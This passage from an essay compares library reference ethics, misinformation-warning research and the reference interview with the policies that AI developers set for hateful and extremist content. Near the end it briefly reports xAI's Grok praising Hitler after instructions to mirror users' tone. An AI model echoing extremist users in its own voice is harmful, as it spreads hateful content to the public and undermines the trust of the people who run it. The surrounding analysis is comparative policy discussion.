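The Münster court assumed that a note might deter readers, and Hilbert asked for evidence. Psychologists have tested warnings many times, though mostly on news headlines and distressing passages rather than whole books.

In their review *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (2023), Martel and Rand concluded that labels on false posts generally reduce belief and sharing. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024), they analysed 21 experiments with 14,133 people and found that labels cut belief in false headlines by about 28 per cent on average, and by about 13 per cent among the people who trusted fact-checkers least. So a warning still has some effect on people who distrust its source, though only about half the average effect.

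The wording of a warning also matters. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which Americans saw false headlines tagged "Disputed", tagged "Rated false", or untagged. Both tags made the headlines seem less accurate, but "Rated false" had the larger effect, which suggests that the Münster library chose the weaker word. A general warning that some articles are misleading made people doubt true headlines as well as false ones.

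Labels can also make unlabeled material seem more reliable. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) called this *The Implied Truth Effect*. In an experiment with 5,271 people, they put warnings on some false headlines and left others unlabeled. People who had seen the warnings rated the unlabeled headlines as more accurate than people who had seen no warnings did.

Readers can reasonably infer that a book without a label is more likely to be accurate if staff have checked the whole collection. Suppose a reader thinks that ten of a library's 100 history books are seriously false, and that the staff have checked all 100 and labelled five of the false ones. Five false books remain among the 95 without labels, so the chance that an unlabelled book is false has fallen from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. The inference fails if nobody checked. Münster labelled two works because readers had complained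 about them, so the lack of a note in any other book was almost no evidence that it was accurate.

The effect was small, and Clayton and colleagues found no sign of it. Pennycook and colleagues also removed it by marking some true headlines as verified, because people then stopped assuming that an unmarked headline had been checked. A library can't easily do the same, because it would have to certify books as true.

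Warnings about upsetting content have a weaker record. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023) combined the available experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes*. The warnings made people more anxious beforehand but no less distressed by the material. In most studies they made no difference to whether people looked at it, and in some they made people more likely to look, so the note might have gained the Münster author readers.

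Detailed corrections have better support. Ecker, Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues (2022) reviewed the field in *The psychological drivers of misinformation belief and its resistance to correction* and found that corrections usually reduce people's reliance on a falsehood without removing it entirely. Corrections work better when they explain why a claim is wrong and what is true instead. They rarely strengthen the false belief.

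The people in these experiments were in a very different position from a teenager who has read racist tracts for months. People can easily stop believing a false headline they read a few minutes ago, but someone who has made friends through an ideology may lose them by abandoning it. The evidence therefore supports correcting specific falsehoods for ordinary readers much more strongly than it supports expecting to persuade committed believers.

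### What an assistant can add to a hateful text

An AI assistant can write a note on a single passage in seconds, so it mostly avoids the labor that keeps libraries from annotating their books. Suppose a student pastes in a page of the *Protocols* and asks what it means. The assistant could add a stock warning that the text contains harmful stereotypes. It could correct a specific falsehood by saying that the meeting described on the page never took place. Or it could explain where the text came from, including how much the forger copied from Joly's satire.

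The stock warning helps the student least. The same warning would fit a page of *Mein Kampf* or a historian's chapter that quotes one, so it gives the student almost no information about this page. ALA's objections to labels apply to it in full, because it offers a judgement without a reason and implies that the reader needs protection. If the assistant adds it only to texts it recognises as hateful, users may also put too much trust in hateful texts it fails to recognise. Such a warning is more useful when the user has no reason to expect abuse. A person who asks about the history of a popular song might well want a warning before reading a racist early verse.

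Correcting a falsehood helps anyone who might believe it, such as someone who found a leaflet on the doormat and wants to know whether its accusation is true. But the assistant has to be right. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people verdicts on news headlines from an early version of ChatGPT. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them. Current models are far more accurate, but the second result is still a reason for an assistant that knows a claim is false to say so, rather than vaguely caution that "some people dispute this".

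An account of where a text came from is often the most useful of these for people who already know that the text is false. A content moderator can use it to recognise the next adaptation of the *Protocols*, and a historian can use it to compare editions. It also lets a doubtful reader check what the assistant says. For some books it isn't enough. Hitler did write *Mein Kampf*, so knowing its origin doesn't refute its claims, and the assistant has to address them one by one.

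If a historian asks the assistant to translate the page, inserting a correction into the translation would spoil it as a document, much as cutting out the offensive passages would. The assistant can translate faithfully and put a short note before or after the text. If the historian has explained that she is editing a collection of antisemitic forgeries, the assistant can leave the note out, because she knows more about the subject than the note would cover.

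A library is usually neutral about a book's false claims because it lends the book without restating them, and everyone can see that the words are the author's. But an assistant that summarises the *Protocols* in its own voice, as an account of what Jewish leaders decided, has asserted a falsehood even if it doesn't praise the text. It can avoid that by attributing each claim to the text.

Attribution is not always enough, though. If someone asks what the leaders decided about the newspapers, the question assumes that the meetings happened. An assistant that answers "according to the *Protocols*, they decided to control them" has said nothing false, but its answer will probably seem to confirm the user's mistake. People expect whoever is answering to mention that the meetings never happened, and ALA's code would require a librarian to do so.

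Keeping quiet is more defensible when the dispute is about values. Rösch thinks libraries owe their readers neutrality between political parties, but not indifference to democratic values. If a user asks for a summary of a party's case for lower immigration, the assistant can give one without judging the policy. If the party's leaflet also uses made-up figures to claim there is a crime wave, the assistant should say that the figures are false, as it should for a leaflet from the other side.

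## How should a librarian answer a worrying question?

An assistant can leave out a correction if it knows that the user is a historian, but most people don't say who they are. Librarians have the same problem, and they deal with it through the reference interview, in which they ask a few questions before looking anything up.

Librarians can't take every question literally, because people often ask for something other than what they need. Halldorsson and Murfin's *The Performance of Professionals and Nonprofessionals in the Reference Interview* (1977) cites two earlier studies of academic libraries, in which such questions made up 21 and 25 per cent of the total.

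### From the question back to the need

The classic account of why this happens is Robert Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968). Taylor taped interviews with special librarians, who work for companies and similar organisations. He pointed out that anyone asking a reference question must describe something they don't know, and distinguished four levels of need behind the question.

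The mother who heard her son repeat an unfamiliar slogan feels only a vague unease at first, which Taylor calls a visceral need. Then she starts to wonder, still loosely, who uses the slogan and whether her son is involved with them. That is the conscious need. With some effort she could ask precisely what a particular neo-Nazi group believes and how it recruits teenagers, which would be the formalised need. Instead, she asks for something she thinks a library will have, books on Nazi Germany. Taylor calls this the compromised need. A librarian who answers it literally will send her to histories of the 1930s that don't mention the group.

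To work back from the compromised need, Taylor's librarians tried to find out five things:

1. What is the subject, and where does it stop?
2. Why does the person want the information?
3. What is the person's background, and what do they know already?
4. How does the question fit the way the library organises its material?
5. What kind of answer will the person accept?

Taylor thought the enquirer's motive was probably the most important thing to find out, because people who can't define what they want can often explain why they need it. One enquirer asked only whether a certain place existed, and the librarian ended up searching for information on rat repellents.

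A librarian told Taylor that the first step was "to be eternally suspicious". This meant suspecting that the first question wasn't what the person really wanted to know, not that the person had bad intentions. The two suspicions are easy to confuse when the question is about neo-Nazis.

Taylor deliberately left out public librarians, so applying his advice in a public library takes some care. An engineer has little reason to mind a company librarian asking what a search is for, since they work for the same firm, but a stranger asking for *Mein Kampf* may well feel accused by the same question. Taylor's librarians also wanted to know an enquirer's status in the organisation, but at a public desk, guesses about someone's background can easily turn into prejudice.

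### Asking without demanding a reason

Librarians often hear that they should never ask "Why do you want this information?" *Asking "Why" Questions in the Reference Interview* (Dewdney and Michell, 1997) explains that such questions are ambiguous and can provoke unhelpful or even hostile replies. The librarian may only want to know which book to fetch, while the reader hears a demand for a justification. Dewdney and Michell suggest that the librarian either put the question in context, for instance by saying how the answer will help with the search, or use a technique called neutral questioning.

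Dervin and Dewdney (1986), in *Neutral questioning*, describe a librarian who asks about the situation that led to the question, the gap in the person's understanding, and how they expect to use the answer. Neutral questions are open, so people can reply in their own words rather than with yes or no. "Tell me more" is also open, but it could lead anywhere. Lin (2010), in *Neutral Questioning*, explains that focusing on situation, gap and use lets the person talk freely while the librarian keeps control of the conversation. Lin also thought the technique needed more empirical research.

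*Are We Getting Warmer?* (Radford and Connaway, 2007), a study of library chat services, gives "How are you hoping to use this information?" as an example of an open question. This wording is almost as direct about purpose as "why", but it assumes that the person has a use for the information and that the librarian will help.

The mother's visit might go like this. She asks where the books on Nazi Germany are. "Upstairs, on the left," says the librarian. "Is there anything in particular you're hoping to find?" The mother hesitates, then says she's more interested in a group that exists now. "What have you come across so far?" the librarian asks. She has heard a slogan and looked at the group's website, which made it sound like a hiking club. "What would you like to be able to do once you know more?" She wants to know whether the group is dangerous, and how to talk to someone who likes it.

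The librarian brings the mother a recent report on the group and a memoir by a man who left a similar one, then asks, "Would you like some of their own writing too, or only what others have written about them?" The mother supposes she should see it. The librarian finds a pamphlet, tells her the group wrote it to win recruits, and shows her the chapter of the report that checks its claims.

The librarian has learnt about the situation, the gap and the use without asking the mother to justify herself. The mother never says who the "somebody" is, and the librarian doesn't ask. If the mother had answered the first question with "No, thanks", she could still have gone upstairs and found the shelf. She could have got the books on Nazi Germany whatever she said, so she had no reason to make up a better answer.

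The same questions would work for a young man who says he is thinking of joining the group. He should get the pamphlet and the report as well, though he may not compare them. One librarian told Taylor that when technical papers disagreed about a figure, only about 1 per cent of the chemists and engineers who asked for them weighed the evidence. Others took the first number in the pile or the one that best suited them. So it would help if the librarian also told the young man which of the pamphlet's main claims are false.

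The American Library Association's reference division, the Reference and User Services Association (RUSA), sets out much of this method in its *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Service Providers* (2023). Librarians should show "nonjudgmental interest", ask both open and closed questions, restate the question to check their understanding, and make no assumptions about the person. They should avoid expressing judgement, especially on controversial or sensitive topics, but also help people assess information for accuracy, authority and bias.

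These instructions are compatible if librarians are meant to avoid judging the reader or the topic. RUSA's 2022 draft made this clearer by telling librarians not to interject value judgements "about the subject matter or the nature of the question". A librarian who tells the young man that the pamphlet's crime figures are false is helping him assess a source, but one who tells him he ought to be ashamed of asking is judging him, and he probably won't come back.

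In *Ethics and the Reference Librarian*, Bunge notes that many articles justify the interview by saying that readers don't really know what they need, which he considers paternalistic. In his view, the librarian knows more about sources and how to search them but has no expertise in the reader's values or goals, and should leave decisions about those to the reader. The mother's interview meets this standard because she decides whether to see the group's own writing.

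Practice often falls short of the guidelines. Halldorsson and Murfin sent seven people posing as confused newcomers to two university libraries in the American Midwest. When these visitors hid a specific need behind a vague request, professional librarians at one library probed further in 19 of 21 cases, while staff without professional training at the other did so in 13. The professionals asked almost routinely what the visitor wanted to look up.

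The professionals did much worse when the visitor's question contained a mistake, such as attributing a poem by Keats to Shelley. Apart from misspelt names, they corrected the mistake in only 5 of 13 cases. They often noticed that something was wrong but asked only a few cursory questions. Halldorsson and Murfin suggest that they may have been short of time or afraid that the visitor would resent more questions. A reader who asks when the meetings described in the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* took place has made the same kind of mistake, and a librarian might be even more reluctant to pursue it.

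### Posing as a dangerous reader

In 1976 Robert Hauptman, then a library school student, tested what librarians do when a reader seems dangerous. *Information Ethics, a Philosophical Approach* (Rootes, 2003) describes the experiment. Hauptman went to six public and seven academic libraries, tried to come across as a person of questionable character, and made sure he was talking to the reference librarian. He asked for material on building a bomb powerful enough to blow up a suburban house.

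Hauptman accused the librarians who helped him of abdicating their responsibility to society. He thought they had followed the professional rule of answering every question without making an ethical judgement. In *Ethics and the Dissemination of Information* (Hauptman, 1991), he recalled that almost nothing had been published on library ethics before his experiment. Articles, books and conferences followed in the 1980s.

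The experiment was weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. Thirteen libraries is a small sample, and the man who judged the librarians had also played the suspect. He couldn't know how suspicious he looked. A better design would have sent a second visitor who asked the same question in an innocent manner, to see whether the librarians treated the two differently.

An observer also can't easily tell whether someone has failed to make an ethical judgement or has made one the observer disagrees with. A librarian who thought the man looked odd but was probably researching a thriller would have behaved exactly like one who thought nothing at all. Hauptman needed to interview the librarians afterwards to tell them apart.

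Robert Dowd repeated the experiment in 1989 with a question about preparing cocaine for use. *Attitudes of UK Librarians and Librarianship Students to Ethical Issues* (Ball and Oppenheim, 2005) reports that the librarians' responses varied but that none refused categorically. Some may still have helped only half-heartedly, and a librarian who merely points a reader to the catalogue may keep him from the information almost as effectively as one who refuses.

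Changing the subject from bombs to drugs also changed the ethical problem, because a bomb kills other people while a drug mainly harms the person who takes it. A librarian who believes adults may take risks with their own health could refuse Hauptman and help Dowd without being inconsistent.

Juznic, Urbanija and colleagues (2001), in *Excuse me, how do I commit suicide?*, tested public libraries in Slovenia. Researchers posing as readers asked for material on suicide and necrophilia, and for photographs of corpses. They assessed what the librarians said, how they behaved, and whether the material was good and appropriate. According to Ball and Oppenheim, the librarians weren't shocked and didn't seem to recognise that they faced an ethical dilemma. Juznic and colleagues concluded that the problem was the quality of the reference service rather than ethical difficulties.

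An earlier study supports that explanation. In *The influence of the librarian's behaviour on the effectiveness of reference services*, Albert and colleagues (1998) found that in more than 30 per cent of cases in Slovene public libraries, the librarian did not ask about the question or try to find out what the person specifically needed. A librarian who treats every enquiry this way will stay calm when asked about suicide, but not because of any commitment to intellectual freedom.

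When the question is about suicide, such a librarian can miss that the person asking may be in danger that evening, though they may also be a nursing student or a bereaved brother. In 1983 the magazine *American Libraries* asked whether it was ethical to help a student find a suicide manual, "and is that all you do?" The second part is the better question. A librarian can ask gently whether the person is all right and tell them where to get help, and should put that ahead of finding the manual. Respect for someone's choices is a poor reason to say nothing when they may be in crisis, though for most subjects Bunge is right to be wary of librarians protecting readers from themselves.

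None of the three experiments used hateful material. Hauptman and Dowd asked for practical instructions, and the Slovenian researchers asked about subjects that many people find disturbing. The experiments show that some librarians will help with alarming questions, but we don't know how the same librarians would have treated a request for a neo-Nazi pamphlet.

### Swan's reply to Hauptman

John Swan, who also argued for access in the dispute over falsehoods in libraries, debated Hauptman in print in 1987. Bunge quotes his main reply: "Reading about bomb building is not the same as bombing." Swan said librarians have faith in a connection between knowledge and responsible action. Dorothy Broderick had similarly written in 1982 that she worried far more about decisions based on ignorance than about those based on information.

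Swan is right that reading isn't bombing, and most people who read about bombs never build one. But Hauptman could accept this and still say that the librarians had some evidence about the man in front of them. Trusting readers in general doesn't settle how a librarian should answer one who has just mentioned blowing up a house. Broderick's argument works better for a political pamphlet than for information about bombs. Reading about a movement may help someone choose more wisely whether to join it, but a person who has already decided to attack a house gains only the means to do it.

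Bunge saw a conflict between a librarian's special obligations to her reader and her general obligations to other people, whom the reader might injure. He thought Hauptman was wrong to frame the issue as a conflict between professional and personal ethics, because a librarian with religious objections to contraception could then refuse to help with a question about it. Under Bunge's framing, a librarian can refuse to help a bomber without claiming a right to refuse whatever offends her conscience.

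By 1988 Hauptman's position was close to this. According to Bunge, Hauptman argued that the librarians in his experiment should have limited their help in order to avoid injury to other people. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much evidence of danger a librarian needs. Bunge says that a vague suspicion is not enough, but that a librarian may refuse if she has "reasonably clear and certain knowledge" that the person intends to use the information to injure somebody or break the law.

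Many librarians seem to want even more evidence than that. In 2003 Ball and Oppenheim asked 100 British librarians and 114 library students whether a librarian might withhold a book on fighting techniques from a violent-looking person who hinted at using them on someone. Among the librarians, 76 per cent said no and 12 per cent said yes. The students were somewhat more willing to withhold the book, with 66 per cent saying no and 20 per cent saying yes.

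The survey reached practising librarians through two professional mailing lists, so it may have attracted people interested in such questions. The question also combined a violent appearance, which is poor evidence, with a hint of intent, which is better evidence. People also don't always do what they say they do in surveys. Only 6 per cent of the librarians approved of giving some readers special treatment, but one respondent could not believe there was "a single librarian in the world" who didn't fast-track requests from friends.

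### What counts as a reason to refuse?

A librarian who hesitates over a request may be reacting to what the reader has said about his plans, to the information itself, or to her own dislike of the subject.

Suppose a man asks where a local rabbi lives and adds that he wants to frighten him. The librarian should refuse because the man has told her he means to harm someone, even if the address is in a directory that anybody can consult. Bunge notes that librarians generally don't think the risk of harassment is serious enough to justify withholding directories, but that they would decide differently if someone clearly meant to use one for violence.

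A hunch is much weaker evidence than a statement. Suppose that 10,000 people ask about a violent group and 10 of them mean harm. Suppose also that librarians have remarkably good instincts, and suspect 8 of those 10 but only 5 per cent of everyone else. They will then suspect about 500 harmless people, so fewer than 2 per cent of the people they suspect will be dangerous. Refusing them all would turn away hundreds of students, journalists and worried parents to stop eight people who could probably find the information elsewhere.

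Bunge also tells librarians to consider how serious the harm would be, so the calculation doesn't settle every case. If a document would make a massacre much easier, even a 2 per cent chance might be too high. A history of a neo-Nazi group adds hardly anything to what a violent man can already do, so a librarian can lend it to someone she has doubts about.

A librarian should refuse some requests because of the content alone. For example, they shouldn't give a stranger workable instructions for killing large numbers of people. Asking why he wants them would help little, because no answer he is likely to give would make it safe. Most hateful works are different. Instructions help an attacker whatever he believes, but a racist pamphlet does harm mainly by persuading people, and those who want to argue against it need to read it too. Some works both persuade and help an attacker, such as a manifesto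 that includes a list of targets. A librarian could offer a history or a news report that explains the manifesto's ideas without reproducing the list.

Distaste for the subject is not a good reason to refuse a request. Photographs of corpses may be revolting, but an art student or a crime novelist might use them, and lending a book of them endangers nobody. Bunge accepts that librarians have opinions, and thinks those who are aware of their opinions are more likely to keep them out of their work.

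One librarian in Ball and Oppenheim's survey said she was unwilling to provide information about abortion herself and would ask a colleague to take over. This could also be a humane arrangement for a Jewish librarian asked for Holocaust denial material, but only if a colleague is available and the reader gets the same service. If the librarian is alone in a village branch, passing the request on may amount to refusing it.

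People often mistake distaste for a sense of danger. A librarian can check by asking herself whether she would refuse equally dangerous information on a subject that didn't disgust her. If she would refuse to lend a fascist's memoir but would lend a manual on knife fighting, she is probably acting on distaste.

### When should an assistant ask a question?

An assistant has less need than a librarian to ask what someone wants, because it can answer the most likely version of the question in seconds and let the user correct it. A librarian who misunderstands may spend ten minutes fetching the wrong books. If the mother types the name of the neo-Nazi group, the assistant can say what the group believes, whether its members have committed violence and how it attracts teenagers. It can then offer to explain the slogan or suggest ways to start a conversation. She gets most of what the librarian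 found without having to explain herself.

A clarifying question is useful when the best answer depends on the user's reply. If a user pastes in a page of the *Protocols* and asks for a translation, the assistant might ask whether she wants to keep the old-fashioned style or just understand the text. She has no reason to lie, because either reply gets her a translation.

If the same assistant asked, "What do you need this for?", and translated the page only if it found the answer acceptable, it would be interrogating the user, however politely it phrased the question. There are good reasons for OpenAI's rule against asking users about their intent in order to decide whether to help them.

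One problem with requiring a reason is that typing a false one takes no effort. The lecturer's note that Regener considered requiring for *Mein Kampf* would have taken some effort to forge, but anyone can type "I am a content moderator". If an assistant explained a coded slogan to anyone who typed those words, recruiters would soon learn to use them. The mother wouldn't know that she needed to give a reason, and might be refused because she had been honest and brief.

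An assistant should still use what people say about themselves to improve its answers. It can give a moderator more detail about the spellings a group uses to evade detection, and give a schoolteacher an explanation that suits a class of 14-year-olds. If the moderator is really a curious neighbour, no harm is done. But if a false claim would lead to serious harm, the assistant shouldn't rely on the claim alone. It can test an answer by imagining it going to everyone who might send the same message, including people who are lying.

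A statement of harmful intent deserves more weight than a respectable excuse, because people seldom gain anything by inventing a harmful intent. Some users are joking, quoting somebody else or writing fiction, so the assistant should read the rest of the conversation before taking the words literally. Asking "You don't mean that, do you?" may not help much, since a person who does mean it can easily see that the safe answer is no. The assistant can decline the part of a request that would help with the harm and still answer an ordinary question about an extremist group's history.

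### What a librarian and an assistant can observe

A librarian can see a reader's face, hear his voice and guess his age. She may notice that he is frightened, that an older man is telling him what to ask, or that he is holding the leaflet he wants to know about. She may have known him for years. Much of this information is missing online. RUSA's 2022 draft warned that the loss of visual cues in virtual reference work can cause misunderstanding and confusion. An assistant that works through typed text has the same handicap and may not realise that a user is twelve or in tears.

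Some of these cues are less reliable than they seem. Hauptman was a library student who meant no harm, so a librarian who refused him because of his manner would have misjudged him. A dangerous person can also dress neatly and act friendly. An AI assistant at least can't judge a typed question by the user's clothes or skin colour, although a name or dialect may still influence its answer.

An assistant does have the exact wording of the conversation. Suppose a user says he is a teacher and asks for the believers' case for the *Protocols*. That is a reasonable request. He then asks for a shorter version that would appeal to lonely boys, and then for one without the phrases that a school's content filter would catch. His requests are now better evidence of his purpose than his stated job is. A librarian might never connect three books lent to him on three different days, particularly if a colleague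 handled one of the loans.

Even the content of a request isn't conclusive evidence of a user's intent, because somebody training moderators might ask for the same things. But it is harder to fake than a job title, because a user who wants the assistant to produce a leaflet aimed at lonely boys has to ask for one, even if he lies about why.

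## What rules do AI developers set for hateful and extremist material?

AI developers publish two kinds of rules on hateful and extremist material. Usage policies set out what customers may not do with a product, much like a library's rules for borrowers. Other documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, describe how the models themselves should behave and are closer to a librarian's code of ethics.

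When OpenAI revised the Model Spec in February 2025, it adopted the phrase "intellectual freedom" and announced that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, still offer users the freedom "to explore, debate, and create with AI". Library codes use "intellectual freedom" more narrowly and don't commit librarians to writing anything for readers. OpenAI's promise includes creating material, and its restrictions on hateful material apply mostly to that activity.

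### OpenAI's rules for its models

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) puts the rules on extremist and hateful content at the top level of authority, called "root". Neither users nor the companies that build products on the model can switch them off.

Companies can make the model stricter, though. OpenAI wants to give them wide latitude and trusts that companies that restrict their users too much will lose business. A firm that sells a homework app could tell the model not to discuss Nazism at all. Competition would do little to help a pupil whose school had chosen the app.

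OpenAI's rule on extremism forbids content that "praises, endorses, or aids extremist agendas that promote violence". The model may discuss such agendas factually or critically, for example in news reporting, history or education. In OpenAI's sample exchanges, a model asked about Islamic State should describe it as a terrorist organisation and report its atrocities. If a user asks for a pamphlet to persuade young people to join, the model should refuse, but it can explain the techniques such pamphlets use, such as promising belonging and dividing the world into "us" and "them". In OpenAI's example of a bad answer, the model disclaims the group's views but still writes the pamphlet. OpenAI comments that the content is forbidden "even with a disclaimer", which is sensible because a recruiter could delete the disclaimer.

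OpenAI's rule on extremist material covers only agendas that promote violence. A movement that wants to abolish elections peacefully is extremist too, but the model could probably write a speech for it. A separate rule allows political persuasion aimed at a broad audience but forbids messages that exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. For example, the model should refuse to write posts meant to turn young British adults against their government by playing on their money worries.

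OpenAI's rule on hateful content forbids slurs, insults and any language that demeans or dehumanises people for characteristics such as race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability. It protects majorities as well. In OpenAI's examples, the model declines to list reasons for putting Christians in camps, and it writes an advertisement for a flatmate but leaves out "no white people". The model may still show hateful content in a critical, analytical or educational context, as long as it doesn't endorse or legitimise that content.

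That exception allows quotation. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a piece of propaganda comparing an ethnic group to parasites and an explanation of the harm it does. A good answer quotes a line, identifies it as antisemitic propaganda and explains how it dehumanises people. A bad answer quotes the same line and adds only that it was a common slogan in the 1930s. OpenAI faults the bad answer for lacking critical framing, but that answer also leaves out the explanation the user asked for. The example doesn't show how the model should treat a historian who asks only for slogans and their dates. She already knows what is wrong with them, and a paragraph of criticism under each would get in her way.

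### Text that the user supplies

OpenAI makes another exception for transformation requests, in which a user supplies a text and asks the model to translate, summarise, classify or edit it. The model should usually comply, even if it would not be allowed to write such material itself. OpenAI reasons that a user who already has the text gains little power to do harm, and that content moderators and others have legitimate uses for the result. This reasoning is disputable, particularly because the rule lets the model correct a text's grammar.

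The user has to paste in the text, because the model is not allowed to retrieve forbidden content from a title or link. A historian can have a page of the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* translated by pasting it in, but may get a refusal after giving only the edition and page number. In a library, by contrast, a reader usually arrives with a title and the librarian finds the book.

The model also must not write new forbidden material, even for research that seems legitimate. A team that wants new examples of hateful leaflets to test its content filter would have to write them itself or collect real ones.

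### What the user says he is planning

OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions when a user's purpose is unclear, and never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. But if the user reveals an illicit plan, the model should refuse, even if it would have given the same information in another context. In OpenAI's example, the model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for a user who asks, but refuse if the user adds that he wants to buy enough explosives to build it, even though the formula is in school textbooks.

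OpenAI says that helping would be "an implicit endorsement of the illicit behavior". Bunge lets a librarian refuse on similar evidence, but because other people might get hurt. His reason is stronger in the case of the man who wants a rabbi's address so that he can frighten him than in the case of the geometry, where refusing to do the calculation would hardly delay anyone. OpenAI's reason covers the geometry, but "endorsement" is an odd word for what is wrong. A shopkeeper who sells a hammer to a man who has just said he plans to commit murder knowingly helps him without saying that he approves.

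OpenAI treats a user who is drawn to an extremist group differently from one who plans a crime. The model should discourage the first user and explain that the ideology is harmful and widely discredited, without lecturing. In OpenAI's example, a user says he is thinking of joining Islamic State because its members say they defend traditions. The approved reply describes the group's violence, warns him about the law and suggests talking to someone he trusts or to a crisis service.

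All of that is true, but the reply doesn't mention traditions, the only reason he gave. A librarian who asked what he had already come across might have learnt which traditions he meant. She could then have found him a memoir by a former member, or an account of how Islamic State treated Muslims who disagreed with it. OpenAI aims to discourage him, which goes further than a librarian's duty to serve him without judgement. That aim seems right when the group murders people, but the approved reply isn't very likely to achieve it.

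### The October 2026 edition

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists minimising harm as one of the five values in the 29 October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, and explains that this means respecting firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable consequences of what the model does.

OpenAI's rules on hateful and extremist material have probably not changed in substance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new editions and found them similar overall. He reports that the order of authority is fundamentally the same and that OpenAI left its "red lines" unchanged, including a commitment that nobody should use its models to facilitate terrorism, genocide or persecution. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarise the updates of December 2025 and August 2026 and mention no change to the rules on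 extremism or hatred. Some of the wording may have changed, however, since Mowshowitz also found many small edits.

Some of the newer general guidance also applies to hateful material. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The question about what the leaders in the *Protocols* decided about newspapers relies on such a premise.

The new edition also addresses the gap between what people ask for and what they need, which reference librarians know well. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might react to relevant information or to consequences they have overlooked. But it warns, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. Bunge had the same worry about some justifications of the reference interview.

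Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The older examples on extremism have the same weakness. Hardly anyone doubts how a model should respond to a request for a recruitment pamphlet. A novelist's request for a persuasive speech for a fascist character is much harder to judge, and none of those examples covers it.

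### Where OpenAI and librarians differ

The table compares library norms with OpenAI's rules of October 2025, except that OpenAI added the rules for teenagers in December of that year.

| Issue | Library norm | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing offensive ideas | Offer all points of view | Allowed, if factual or critical |
| Asking why someone wants material | Ask about the need, without demanding a reason | Never ask in order to decide whether to refuse |
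| A stated plan to hurt someone | Bunge: the librarian may refuse | The model should refuse |
| Comment on hateful works | ALA opposes labels that pass judgement | Quotations of propaganda need critical framing |
| Someone drawn to extremism | Serve without judging | Discourage without lecturing |
| Teenagers | ALA: age should not limit use of the library | Extra protections for ages 13 to 17 |
| Fear of controversy | Not a reason to reject a book | Protecting the company's reputation is a stated goal |
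| Writing new hateful text | The codes don't discuss it | Forbidden |

OpenAI and librarians agree most closely on the danger of imposing their own morality. OpenAI doesn't want to end up "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", and the ALA warns librarians against much the same thing.

OpenAI and the ALA differ on how much an institution may protect itself. One of OpenAI's three goals for the Model Spec is to keep the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. The ALA doesn't let librarians turn down a book for a similar reason. OpenAI deserves some credit for stating this motive openly, since plenty of institutions act on it without admitting it. A company that won't let its model explain *Mein Kampf* for fear of bad headlines is behaving like a timid librarian. The motive is more respectable when the company won't let its model write a sequel,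 because no library has ever had to produce such material.

Unlike the British and Canadian library codes, OpenAI's rules forbid much that is legal, at least in the United States. As a private company, OpenAI is free to do this, and a user who dislikes its rules can try another assistant. Switching helps less if all the leading companies have similar rules.

OpenAI also treats teenagers differently from adults because it believes they benefit from clearer boundaries and less exposure to potentially harmful content. The Library Bill of Rights, however, states that a person's age should not limit their right to use a library. A fifteen-year-old writing about Nazi propaganda needs to see some of it, and whether OpenAI's approach allows this depends largely on what the company counts as harmful.

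### Other developers

Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's constitution for its assistant Claude as emphasizing character and virtue, in contrast to the principles and rules of action in OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude therefore has to rely more on judgement in cases that OpenAI covers with a rule. ALA's Code of Ethics similarly leaves librarians to rely on their own judgement.

In the version it published in January 2026, Anthropic suggests a way to exercise that judgement. Claude usually can't check who it is talking to, so it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and ask which response would be best for all of them. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to hurt people. It can fulfil others even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answer can do little damage.

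The question "What is the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*?" is easy on this test. Even if every sender were an antisemite, a truthful answer would tell them that the book is a forgery and make them no more dangerous. Most people who request an updated version aimed at lonely boys might be teachers and moderators, but every sender would get working propaganda, and a few would use it. With this test, an assistant estimates, perhaps wrongly, who sends such requests and how much harm the answer could do, instead of trying to tell from a line of text whether one person is lying, which nobody can do.

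Anthropic also asks Claude to generally keep its opinions to itself on questions where reasonable people disagree because of their values, but to say plainly what is true where the evidence is clear. Claude should also be able to make the best case for a position it doesn't hold, in terms that its supporters would recognise. A good reference librarian does something similar when she finds a reader the best defence of a policy she dislikes. Anthropic's usage policy limits this by forbidding customers to use Claude to promote violent extremism, terrorism or hateful behaviour.

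Google's policy for its generative AI products, as revised in December 2024, also bans uses that promote violent extremism or hatred. But Google allows exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Google therefore has more room than OpenAI to help a novelist or film-maker, but users can't easily predict when it will make an exception.

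Meta's policy for its Llama models forbids using them to promote violence or terrorism. The policy is hard to enforce, because anyone can download the models and run them on their own computer, where Meta can't see what the models write.

A badly chosen rule can do serious damage. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, praised Hitler in posts on the social network X. xAI blamed instructions that told Grok not to worry about offending people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which it said led Grok to echo extremist users. Foskett wanted librarians to take on a reader's politics, like a chameleon, only for as long as it took to find the right books, whereas Grok published its users' politics in its own name.

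### What librarians say about AI

The library profession has also begun to write rules for AI, though for libraries that use it rather than companies that build it. An ALA working group prepared *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* (2026) for the association's annual conference. The guidance covers chatbots and the AI features that suppliers add to catalogues and databases.

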